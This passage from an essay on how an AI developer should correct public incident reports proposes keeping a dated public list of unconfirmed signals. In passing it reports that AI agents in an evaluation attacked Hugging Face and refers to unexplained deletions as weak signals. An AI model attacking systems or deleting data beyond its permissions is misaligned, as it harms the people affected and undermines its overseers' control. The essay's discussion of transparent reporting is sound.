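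Anthropic added a note dated 3 August to its July post, correcting the name of the evaluation in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It put the much larger change of September in a separate post, and added no note to the July paragraph that describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an interim update of 31 August, mentioned that an in-depth analysis was under way, but someone who finds only the July post will still read an explanation that the company has withdrawn. One sentence in the July post, with a link to the September one, would fix this. OPERA's physicists did better when they corrected their report of faster-than-light neutrinos, because the new version of their paper describes both the anomaly and the faults that caused it.

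Unconfirmed signals should stay visible. The company could keep a public list, as the European Medicines Agency does, and give each entry a date, the count and exposure at the time, and a current status. "Open" would mean that a study is running or that its result was inconclusive. "Confirmed" would mean that the finding passed the test set for it. "Not supported" would apply only if the study produced good evidence against an increase large enough to matter.

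If the company removed entries once they stopped looking worrying, it would lose the chance to connect two weak signals, such as a few extra deletions in May and a few more in October after an update to the same part of the model. But competitors and journalists can quote an open entry on a public list as if it were a finding. The company can reduce this risk by putting each entry's status in its title, so that anyone who copies the title also copies the word "open".
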